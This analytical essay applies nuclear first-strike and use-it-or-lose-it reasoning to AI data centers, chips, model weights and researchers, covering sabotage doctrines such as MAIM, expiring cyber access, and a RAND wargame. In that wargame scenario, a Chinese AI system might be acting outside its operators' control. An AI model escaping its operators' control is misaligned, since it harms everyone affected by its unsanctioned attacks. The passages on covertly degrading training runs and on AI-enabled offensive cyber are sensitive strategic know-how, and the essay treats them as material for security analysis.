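# Use-it-or-lose-it reasoning applied to AI data centers and research capacity

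## The nuclear comparison and the AI assets it is applied to

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use an asset now because an enemy may destroy it before its owner can use it later. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where a government whose missiles could be destroyed on the ground has a reason to launch them early in a crisis. In the 1950s, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter explained why this makes vulnerable weapons dangerous to both sides. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a related argument about artificial intelligence, that great powers will threaten to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. If this is right, a state may come to fear attacks on its data centers much as it once feared attacks on its missile silos.

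Suppose a state trails its rival in AI and keeps most of its computing power in a few very large data centers, and its leaders come to believe that the rival may bomb or sabotage those sites. If the sites were missile bases, that fear could give the leaders a reason to attack first. Does the same fear give them a reason when the sites hold computers, which cannot be fired at an enemy and whose value lies largely in what they will produce in later years?

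People in Washington already discuss the attack that such a state would fear. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that American policymakers hold a scenario exercise on when and how they could intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Its author, Jacob Stokes, also lists military strikes on the data centers behind a Chinese AGI among the extreme actions that Washington should consider in some circumstances. An entry in the OECD's international register of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes this only as a proposal for strikes. The entry's summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, omits that the formal recommendation is for an exercise. Still, a Chinese planner would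 have grounds for worry, and would also know that Iran hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, as CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* recounts.

The United States is the leading power and China the trailing power, at least in compute, the processing power available for training and running AI models. CNAS (2025) describes the current route to better AI as amassing compute, in the form of specialized chips in massive data centers. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, the China researcher Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. He put the combined 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Chan said that American export controls on advanced chips and a shortage of capital hold the Chinese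 laboratories back, but his conclusion was conditional: the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the same strategic logic covers any pair of rivals, and that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others because it has little hope of competing.

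### Terms from nuclear strategy

A first strike is a state's opening attack in a conflict, meant to destroy the enemy's important assets before the enemy can use them. In the nuclear case, those assets are mostly weapons, such as missiles in silos, bombers on runways and submarines in port, along with the command posts that would order their use. The weapons that survive and can still strike back make up the retaliatory force. The usual example is a missile submarine at sea, because an attacker can't destroy it without finding it.

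Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even when it fears attack. Large retaliatory forces that can survive a first strike do much to produce it when both sides have them. A government then gains little by striking first, because the other side will retaliate anyway, and if it fears a strike it can wait to see whether the alarm is false. If its forces are vulnerable, waiting risks losing them.

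Strategists also distinguish two reasons for striking early. A state makes a preemptive strike because it believes the enemy is about to attack. The textbook case is Israel's attack in June 1967 on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai. A state makes a preventive strike because it expects the enemy to become stronger later, whether or not the enemy plans to attack now. Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq was preventive, because Iraq was not about to attack and Israel feared a bomb that Iraq might build years later.

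Most of what analysts have written about attacks on AI concerns prevention. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, calls preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AI race. He defines it broadly as action to weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether, by armed force or related means such as cyberattack. For the narrower notion of preventive war, in which a state fights now because fighting later looks less promising, he cites the RAND study *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006). The temptation can arise on either side of the race. Burdette and Demelash write in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a state might go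 to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival, though they judge such a war unlikely in absolute terms.

The leaders of the trailing power, whose data centers are threatened, must decide whether to preempt an attack they believe is coming. They may also want to attack because the leading power is pulling away, but they would have that motive even if their own data centers were safe. An argument that conflates the two motives will overstate how much the data centers' vulnerability contributes to the incentive to attack.

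### What there is to destroy

Mueller's list of possible targets in Kreps and colleagues includes laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power lines, the models themselves and the people around them, including investors. Here, "AI assets" refers to the main items: data centers, the chips in them, trained models, chip factories and the people who do AI research. These assets differ a good deal in how an enemy could destroy them and in what the owner would lose.

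**Buildings and power supply.** A data center provides chips with floor space, electricity, cooling and connections to the outside. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in June 2026, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars describe the sites as large, fixed, costly to build, and dependent on local power, water and data lines that an enemy can also attack. A single training run, the long computation that produces a model, could soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Developers are planning even larger campuses, including an eleven-gigawatt site in Texas and one in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline. An owner cannot move such a site and would have to pay full price to build a second one. An attacker could disable a site without destroying its buildings. *Data Centers at Risk* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025) highlights the transformers, copper cabling and fiber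 optics that data centers depend on, and losing the transformers would stop the chips without damaging them.

Destroying a data center can stop the work it does today, prevent it from training future models, or both. Fortune (2026) reported that David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, believes nearly every military function depends on storing, moving and processing data at speed and scale. If so, bombing the right data centers would weaken an enemy's forces at once. But Deptula was speaking of data infrastructure in general. A site that only trains new models contributes little to current operations, so destroying it would mainly deprive the owner of future models. Many sites do both kinds of work, which makes it hard to tell from outside what a given strike would achieve.

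**Chips.** AI data centers do their computing on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar specialized chips, packed closely together. Training can take a cluster of more than 100,000 of them. Unlike the buildings, the chips can be unplugged, loaded on trucks and installed elsewhere, but it is difficult to find other sites that can power and cool them. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, put the draw of an AI rack at over one hundred kilowatts, compared with five to fifteen for a rack of ordinary processors, and they doubt that many existing facilities could practically take the newer cooling systems. A state that wanted to scatter its chips before an attack would therefore need to have prepared the sites in advance. Destroying chips removes compute for running present models as well as for training new ones, and only a factory can make more. A country that is behind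 in AI and under export controls would have particular trouble replacing them.

**Weights.** A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The weights are stored as a file. Even for a very large model, this file fits on a handful of drives, so the owner can keep copies in several cities or in another country. The training code is as easy to copy. Destroying one copy doesn't deprive the owner of anything if another is out of the attacker's reach. An unfinished training run can also survive an attack, because engineers save the weights at intervals and can resume from the last saved version if they stored it at another site.

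Copies of a model's weights are useless without chips to run them. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. A state that kept its model files but lost its data centers would face the same problem. Copies also protect against destruction much better than against tampering. If an intruder alters a model during training and nobody notices, every copy will include the change. Delaney adds that a rival could make the owner unable to trust the model for sensitive military work just by claiming to have planted malicious code.

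**Chip factories** supply processors for new data centers and replacements for processors that wear out or are destroyed. A factory for advanced chips is as immovable as a data center and harder to duplicate, because it needs equipment from a small number of suppliers and an experienced workforce. Losing one would slow the growth of compute but leave every working data center running. The loss would matter far more to a state that had also lost its data centers and was trying to re-equip them. The most advanced AI chips come overwhelmingly from Taiwan, so for the United States this asset lies partly outside its own territory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat that dependence as a serious weakness in the American position.

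**Researchers.** Researchers design the models, decide which experiments get scarce compute, and find out why training runs fail. They can fly elsewhere, but no one can copy them, although colleagues can learn much of what they know from papers, code and internal notes. Losing a team would mean losing its unwritten sense of what is worth trying, which new people need years to acquire. An attacker might kill researchers or frighten them into stopping. Delaney's ranking of hostile actions by severity places repeated assassination of leading researchers above covert sabotage and below missile strikes.

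### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In March 2025 they described what they regard as a new form of deterrence, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They are concerned about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

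The argument is that a state building such a system could either keep control of it and undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger every state, including itself. Rivals do badly in both cases, so they have reason to stop the project before it is complete. A state that makes what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" must therefore expect "preventive sabotage". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter summary, *Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that the threat of intervention alone might be enough.

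Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible forms of sabotage roughly from quiet to violent. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. Insiders or hackers could then covertly spoil the work, for instance by degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that was not enough, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on data centers' cooling systems or nearby power plants. The next step would be physical attacks on the data centers themselves, which they think are probably unnecessary, and the last would be broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney extends the range to nuclear weapons, including a high-altitude detonation whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across a continent. He expects states to be much less willing to use the more extreme means.

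The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side launches a nuclear first strike because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues think the same restraint already applies to the leading AI states. In their view, each state holds back from a bid for dominance because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and it expects its rivals to do so. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come while the rival was still building. Unless the two states were already fighting, the sabotage would be the first attack.

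That makes it preventive, as the Osirak raid was. The debate uses these terms more loosely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that states would threaten to "preemptively sabotage" projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival, though the danger they have in mind is a rival's coming superiority, which need not involve any plan to attack.

Delaney breaks the thesis into three claims, using the United States as the example of a leading state. First, China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, this expectation will lead China to resort to sabotage. Third, the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. He also separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should, since Hendrycks and colleagues defend both. For the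 second claim to hold, he requires the attacks to delay American AI development by at least six months. Delay here means how much later a state reaches a given AI capability because of an attack, and it is what the saboteur is trying to achieve.

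## Why vulnerable weapons can push a state to strike first

In the late 1950s the United States relied mainly on bombers to carry nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) cites an average from congressional hearings of 31 flying hours a month, or about four percent of the time. On some of those flights the aircraft carried no bombs and only part of their fuel. A Soviet attack without warning would have caught nearly all the bombers at their bases.

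Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, wrote that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." He was arguing against a widespread belief that two nuclear-armed countries deter each other more or less automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet attack would be folly even if Moscow had ten thousand missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could survive any explosion unless they were inside the bomb crater, he put the chance that one of them would survive at around one in a million. A surviving bomber would still need an order to retaliate, enough fuel to reach Soviet territory, a way past the air defenses and a target that wasn't protected by shelters.

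Spreading the bombers over more bases would not solve the problem cheaply. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a Soviet missile that could destroy it cost perhaps sixteen million. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter still put the cost ratio at about ten to one in the attacker's favor.

His main worry was that exposed bombers would tempt the Soviet Union to attack. But he also thought Soviet leaders might strike because not striking looked more dangerous, and he listed fear of an American attack as one possible reason. The bombers could not survive a Soviet strike but could do terrible damage if they took off first, so Soviet leaders had reason both to fear them and to attack them.

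The bombers' owner faces a pressure of its own, which can be written as an argument:

1. The bombers can harm the enemy now.
2. The enemy can destroy them on the ground.
3. Once destroyed, they can harm no one.
4. Striking first therefore beats being struck first.

The conclusion compares only two ways for a war to begin, with an attack by the government or an attack by its enemy. A government is usually better off with no war at all, so this comparison alone can't justify attacking first. The government also needs to know how likely the enemy is to attack.

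### When fear of attack justifies attacking

Suppose a state loses nothing if there is peace, loses *a* if it strikes first, and loses *b* if it is struck first, where *b* is larger than *a*. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy will attack if the state waits. The expected loss from waiting is then *p* × *b*, and the loss from striking is *a* whatever the enemy was planning. A state that wants to minimize its expected loss strikes when *p* × *b* is greater than *a*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

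Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived a slightly more general form of this rule, in which peace can have any value. He called the threshold the "critical risk" and wanted it to be high on both sides.

The threshold depends on how vulnerable the weapons are. If *b* is set at 100, *a* is a percentage of what the state would lose if the enemy struck first. When two countries keep their bombers at a few known bases, whichever strikes first catches most of the other's force on the ground and suffers only a weak reply, so *a* might be 40. A government in this position does better to attack once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40 percent. If both countries instead have missile submarines and keep most of them at sea, a surprise attack finds few of them and retaliation arrives almost in full, so *a* might be 90. The government should then hold its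 fire unless it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 90 percent.

Governments are seldom that sure in a crisis, and they often rely on warning systems that make mistakes. Ellsberg argued that when the critical risk is low, even a very ambiguous signal, of the kind any warning system occasionally produces, could make attacking look rational. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real preparations for an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a thousand, an alarm raises it to about 9 percent, and even the owner of exposed bombers should wait. If a crisis has already pushed the chance up to 5 percent, the same alarm raises it to about 84 percent, which is far above the threshold for the bombers but still below the one for the submarines.

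A government that fears for its data centers, rather than its weapons, could apply the same rule with its own values for *a* and *b*.

### Two reasons why going first costs less

The gap between *a* and *b* has two sources, which discussions of "use it or lose it" often conflate. A state that strikes first uses weapons that the enemy would otherwise have destroyed, and it destroys enemy weapons before the enemy can fire them. Only the first is use-it-or-lose-it pressure in the strict sense. A state whose own forces were perfectly safe could still want to destroy the enemy's bombers on the runway.

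In the bomber case the gap is 60. Suppose 20 of those points come from the state's own bombers, which it could use against the enemy's armies and ports if it launched them in time, and the other 40 come from enemy bombers it would catch on the ground. If the enemy moves all its weapons out of reach, striking first saves the state only its own bombers, so the loss from going first, *a*, rises from 40 to 80 and the threshold rises to 80 percent. If the state instead protects its own weapons while the enemy's stay exposed, the loss from being struck first, *b*, falls to 80, *a* stays at 40, and the threshold is 50 percent. If both sides protect their weapons, *a* and *b* are both 80, and the state gains nothing by going first even when it is certain of an attack.

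With these invented numbers, the exposure of the enemy's weapons matters more than the exposure of the state's own. The two are harder to separate in real forces, because a state needs its own weapons to destroy the enemy's. But the exercise shows that a government can reduce the danger of war by making its rival's weapons safer from attack, or at least by not threatening them.

Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, made much the same distinction between weapons in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Some weapons are useless for retaliation because they are too vulnerable to survive a first strike. Others lose most of their value if the owner waits, because they are meant to find and destroy the enemy's forces before they are launched. Schelling contrasted both with a well-hidden, inaccurate weapon that can devastate a country but can't damage its striking force. He called a weapon that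 can hurt only people "profoundly defensive" because its owner gains nothing by using it first.

Schelling's remark shows that the numbered argument lacks a premise, namely that harming the enemy benefits the weapons' owner. If a state's exposed missiles can hit only cities, firing them early will destroy those cities but leave its own people no safer. The premises create real pressure to strike early only if doing so wins the state something it would otherwise lose, such as a battle or protection from part of the enemy's attack.

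Ellsberg applied his analysis to a proposal of the time that appeared to strengthen deterrence by placing slow-to-launch intermediate-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. He argued that a well-planned Soviet attack would destroy the missiles at the outset, so they would barely change what the Soviet Union suffered if it struck first but would greatly increase what it suffered if the United States did. The Soviet *b* would therefore rise while the Soviet *a* stayed about the same, which lowers the threshold. Because the missiles would make an American first strike more rewarding, Soviet leaders would also have reason to think one more likely.

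Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on Wohlstetter's paper, agreed with him that deterrence depends on what would survive an enemy attack, but drew a different conclusion, that American strength had to be "overwhelming". On Ellsberg's reasoning, more weapons help only if they can survive, and a large exposed force mostly gives the enemy more reason to strike soon.

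### How each side's fear feeds the other's

So far *p* has been a number that the government estimates. But the enemy is making its own estimate, and each side's fear may give the other a reason to be afraid. Schelling (1958) examined this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

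Schelling tried to show how two rational players' fears of attack could build on each other until one of them fired, and at first he could not. In his example, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. Each also knows the chance that the other will attack irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20 percent on both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait, even though each knows the other fears an attack.

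If one side's chance of a senseless attack rises to 80 percent, the other side does better to attack, since attacking is then worth 0.1 and waiting −0.14. The erratic side can see this, so it attacks too. With these payoffs, attacking becomes the better choice once the chance passes 50 percent. (The *a*/*b* rule would put the threshold at 33 percent because it leaves out the possibility that the enemy is already attacking, in which case a strike loses the benefit of surprise.) Schelling therefore found no gradual spiral, because fear of the other side's fear adds nothing to the danger until the chance passes the threshold, at which point war becomes certain.

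He got one when he gave the players imperfect warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. For a given budget, its owner can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will normally demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival is then in greater danger and has the same reason to demand less evidence, so both make war more likely without either deciding to start one.

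Both sides would be better off if they agreed to require stronger evidence before striking. Schelling showed that if they were equally likely to attack on purpose and had to use identical systems, they would do best with no warning systems at all. He doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement, because inspectors cannot check in advance how officers will read ambiguous evidence in an emergency. He thought it more practical to improve the warning equipment, and suggested that the richer side might even pay for the other's.

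### Launching on warning and riding out an attack

A state with exposed forces has options besides attacking first or losing everything. It can adopt launch on warning, firing after its sensors report an incoming attack but before the warheads land. It can also plan to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives.

Launch on warning eases the pressure to preempt because the government can wait until missiles are in the air instead of guessing the enemy's intentions days ahead. By then the attacking weapons have left their bases, so a launch will save the state's own weapons but can destroy only those the enemy has held back. The remaining pressure is almost purely use-it-or-lose-it, and the government must decide within the missiles' flight time, which is about half an hour between continents and can be much less from a submarine near the coast.

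A false alarm is less dangerous with bombers because they can turn back. Wohlstetter described the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which crews took off on warning and turned back unless they received an order to continue. No one can reliably recall a missile, so he expected leaders to demand much clearer evidence before firing one, and perhaps never to fire it. In 1960 Air Force Magazine introduced Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* with a call for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash.

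A state that can ride out an attack does not need to act on a warning, and RAND's "Rideout" proposal applies this idea to AI facilities. In the nuclear case, it works only if enough weapons survive to make retaliation terrible. One way to ensure this is to have many weapons. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the enemy needs a little over 200 to bring it below that level. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Schelling concluded that a treaty limiting both sides to a few missiles each could be more dangerous than one that allowed them many. His arithmetic assumes that the attacker must aim at each missile separately, so it does not apply to Wohlstetter's bombers,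 which were parked together by squadron.

Hiding the weapons is a more dependable way to ride out an attack, and by the end of the Cold War the two superpowers had jointly endorsed it. In a statement of 1 June 1990, reproduced by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their next arms talks would emphasize "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike" and give priority to "highly survivable systems". They also agreed to seek fewer warheads on each missile. A land-based missile with ten warheads gives its owner two reasons to strike first. An enemy can destroy all ten warheads with one or two of its own, so the owner could lose a great deal by waiting, and the same ten could destroy several enemy missiles if the owner went first.

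In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the statement the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date and warn that superintelligent AI could undo it by making retaliatory forces vulnerable again. The statement set aims for later negotiations but did not limit any weapons. The United States and Russia signed the START II treaty in 1993, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect.

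### How rarely states preempt

The political scientist Dan Reiter found fewer preemptive wars than we would expect if vulnerable forces push states to strike first. In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen", a 1995 article in *International Security*, he classed three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. None of these is a clear case of a state using weapons to avoid losing them. Israel's airfields were exposed in 1967, but most of what it gained by striking first came from destroying Egypt's air force on the ground.

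Bargaining theory offers one explanation for the small number. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that because war is costly to both sides, there is normally a range of settlements that both prefer to fighting, and that an advantage to striking first narrows this range. Suppose two states dispute a territory and a war would cost each of them 20 percent of the territory's value. The range is then 40 percentage points wide. If striking first improves either state's chance of winning by 10 points, the range shrinks by 10 points at each end, leaving 20. Only an advantage of more than 20 points would rule out every settlement. Few first strikes offer a large enough advantage, especially when the costs of war include nuclear retaliation. A smaller advantage still leaves less room for compromise when something else goes wrong.

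Striking first can also do political damage that a purely military estimate of *a* leaves out. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, was almost certain that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. She still refused her chief of staff's request for a preemptive air strike, largely because she feared that the United States would not help a country that had fired first.

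Defenders of the nuclear argument answer that the evidence is in what governments do in peacetime, not in the number of wars. Governments that feel pressure to strike first spend money and take risks to relieve it. From 1961 to 1968, the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. Wohlstetter had warned that more armed flights would mean more accidents, and bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive material in both places.

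False alarms are the other reason vulnerable weapons can push a state to strike first. In November 1979, a training scenario ran by mistake on the computers of the North American air defense command and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. Commanders alerted missile crews and sent up fighters before radar stations reported no sign of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five.

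These incidents can also support Reiter's argument, since in each one people under great pressure waited. But by then both countries had missile submarines at sea, so the officers who waited were not risking their country's entire ability to retaliate. Almost all of Reiter's 67 wars were between states without nuclear weapons. His count is good evidence that exposed forces seldom start a war by themselves. It is much weaker evidence about a nuclear crisis in which both sides' forces are exposed and an alarm sounds, because governments have spent heavily to avoid ever being in one.

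## What "using" a data center could mean

The bomber argument assumes that the bombers can harm the enemy now. It is less clear what the owner of a data center could do with it in the days or weeks before an expected attack. The owner could use the AI systems that run there to fight. It could also hurry to finish or release a model, copy the weights to other sites, offer to give up the program in exchange for concessions, or bring in other forces to defend the site. An exposed missile creates pressure to strike because waiting loses the chance to use it, and using it is an attack that harms the rival. Few uses of a data center have all of these features.

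| Use | Does the owner lose the chance by waiting? | Does it harm the rival? | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting with the AI systems | Yes, unless they can run elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Rushing a training run or release | Yes, if the attack comes before the work is done | Not directly | No |
| Copying the weights | Only if no copy exists yet | No | No |
| Trading the program for concessions | Yes | No | No |
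| Defending the site with other forces | No for air defenses, possibly for strikes on enemy launchers | Only the strikes do | Only the strikes are |

### Data centers that help to fight

According to Ma (2026), in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, AI-powered platforms from the software company Palantir helped American and Israeli forces strike thousands of targets in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, and the war showed that AI can combine data from many sources and quickly supply targeting information. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later recalled his alarm that such software might fail or refuse a request in the next fight of this kind. His worry came from a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over its terms of use, but a commander who lost the software mid-campaign because a data center was bombed would have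 much the same problem.

A data center that runs this kind of software satisfies the first premise. Suppose an air force can hit 1,000 targets in the first week of a war with the software and 600 without it. An enemy that destroys the data center at the start avoids 400 hits. If the owner expects that attack, it has a reason to begin the war while the software still works. In terms of the *a*/*b* rule, the site's exposure has raised *b*. The pressure to strike first is smaller than with bombers, because an air force that loses its targeting software still has its aircraft and human analysts.

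The size of the loss depends on whether the same software can run somewhere else. Vogt and Kollars estimate in their Modern War Institute article that serving a model to users takes about half the power of a training facility. Serving is also easier to divide among sites than training. A training run normally needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, whereas separate sites can answer separate requests from analysts. An armed force with spare chips at several bases could therefore lose one site and continue with slower service.

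Moving the data may be harder than moving the model, because a backup site can still use a month-old model but needs recent satellite pictures for targeting. Secrecy also limits the choice of backup sites, since a commander can't send classified data to whichever commercial data center has room. These obstacles are reasons to prepare the backup in peacetime, and a state that hasn't done so would have something to lose by waiting.

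The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf are poor evidence of how much an armed force would lose, because the disruption that Vogt and Kollars describe fell on banks and payment platforms. An enemy might also attack the software instead of the buildings. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an exercise the center ran in July 2026 with members of two House committees. The members played the U.S. government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The agent attacked the AI-enabled software that handled American military logistics. A second data center running the same flawed software offers little protection against that kind of attack.

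### Breaking into networks

An AI system that breaks into computer networks is closer to being a weapon itself, since it can harm an enemy without any aircraft. Governments plan to use such systems. Kraprayoon and Ee point out in *When AI runs the operations* that the American cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to adopt AI agents for "network defense and disruption".

AI companies plan for such systems too. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

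The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the cyber skills of advanced AI models. In 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks these models could complete was doubling about every eight months. That trend is a guide to real attacks only if the test tasks resemble them, and success in a test doesn't mean a model could beat an alert defender on a real network.

A serious cyber operation might need only a small fraction of a large data center's compute. An article in Just Security on highly autonomous cyber agents sets its threshold at operations that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months, with a budget of at least a million dollars. Its example is the theft of millions of security-clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management, where Chinese intelligence spent months inside the network. If an AI system could do the same job and its operator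 spent the entire million on renting AI chips at three dollars an hour each, that would pay for about 330,000 chip-hours, or some 150 chips running around the clock for three months. A training cluster of 100,000 chips has more than six hundred times as many.

The price is an assumption, but even if it is off by a factor of ten, a single campaign would need only a small part of an ordinary AI data center and could move to another one. The people running the campaign also don't need to own the chips. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's model, for most of the hands-on work in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. The attackers relied on an American company's computers, and Anthropic closed their accounts when it found out.

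Capable models are also spreading to people with little training. In an earlier study, RAND researchers found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with offensive cyber tasks, and that participants almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI available by April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. If novices can gain these capabilities from models they can buy, a government is unlikely to depend on a single data center for them.

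A very large cyber offensive, however, would need a substantial and visible facility. A hundred simultaneous campaigns of the size just described would take 15,000 chips. In the most extreme version of the idea, Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" that completely disables the enemy's ability to reply in kind, The Washington Times (2025) reported. If only one enormous data center could mount such a strike, its owner would be in much the same position as a state with exposed bombers, because the site could disarm the enemy but the enemy could destroy it first.

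Mitre was describing a possible development, and his example covers only retaliation by cyberattack. Missile submarines would still be at sea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics of cyber operations to explain why the publicly known ones have mostly had tactical effects and fallen short of what strategists expected. He expects AI to change all three, though not to the same degree. Until they change a good deal, a state that uses its cyber agents early will probably cause useful disruption but not disarm its opponent.

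### Access that expires

In cyber operations, an intruder usually depends on hidden access to the enemy's network and may lose that access before using it. The access might be a stolen password, a flaw the owner hasn't repaired, or a small program left behind in an earlier break-in. It works until the owner finds it or happens to replace the machine.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists the importance of surprise and "likely to be first strike weapons" among the features of cyber conflict, and expiring access is one good reason for both. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev worked out the timing problem in "Timing of Cyber Conflict", a 2014 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguished a cyber capability's persistence, *P*, from its stealth, *S*. Persistence is the chance that the capability will still work next time if its owner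 doesn't use it now, and stealth is the same chance if the owner does.

A simple version of the choice uses these two numbers. Let *V* be the value of the access next month if it still works, and *g* the state's gain from using it today. Using it today is worth *g* + *S* × *V*, and waiting is worth *P* × *V*. The state should use the access today when *g* is greater than (*P* − *S*) × *V*.

Suppose *V* is 100 and the intruder is considering sabotage, which is easy to notice, so *S* is only 0.3. If unused access has a 95 percent chance of lasting another month, the sabotage must be worth more than 65 to justify using the access. If the enemy starts repairing its networks much faster and that chance drops to 50 percent, the sabotage only has to be worth more than 20. (*V* will fall too, because access that survives this month may not survive the next, and that lowers the threshold further.)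 Sabotage worth 40 was not justified last month but is now, even though the intruder's estimate of whether the enemy will attack has not changed.

RAND has run games in which people faced this situation. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, in which players responded to imagined advances in AI. One of the five scenarios was called Cyber Surprise. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, gives the fullest account of it, covering six sessions with RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior national-security officials. The players acted as members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in emergencies.

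In the scenario, US intelligence learns that China has built an AI system named LING MAO that can analyze and write code and repair its weaknesses. As the system comes into service, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive, since the AI might be acting outside its operators' control or a third party might be exploiting the confusion.

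Many players wanted to escalate, and several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". That phrase exactly describes the proposal to exploit the remaining access before it disappeared. Sabotaging LING MAO would have been a preventive attack, because the players feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. Some also suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model, which fits neither category.

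The perishable asset here was American access to Chinese computers. That access would have expired even if every American data center had been safe from attack, and an attack on an American data center would not by itself have ended it. Passwords and lists of flaws are small files, and a hidden program in an enemy network can take orders from a new server if its owner has kept the keys. The risk to crisis stability therefore comes from network repair. An AI system that fixes its owner's software is as defensive as a technology gets, but when it is switched on, every intruder has reason to expect to lose access soon.

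The sessions are modest evidence for how real governments would act, because role-players don't face real retaliation and these players felt they had little reliable intelligence about either side's AI. Still, experienced people used the nuclear phrase "use it or lose it" when the missile balance gave them little reason to, and a real cabinet committee might do the same.
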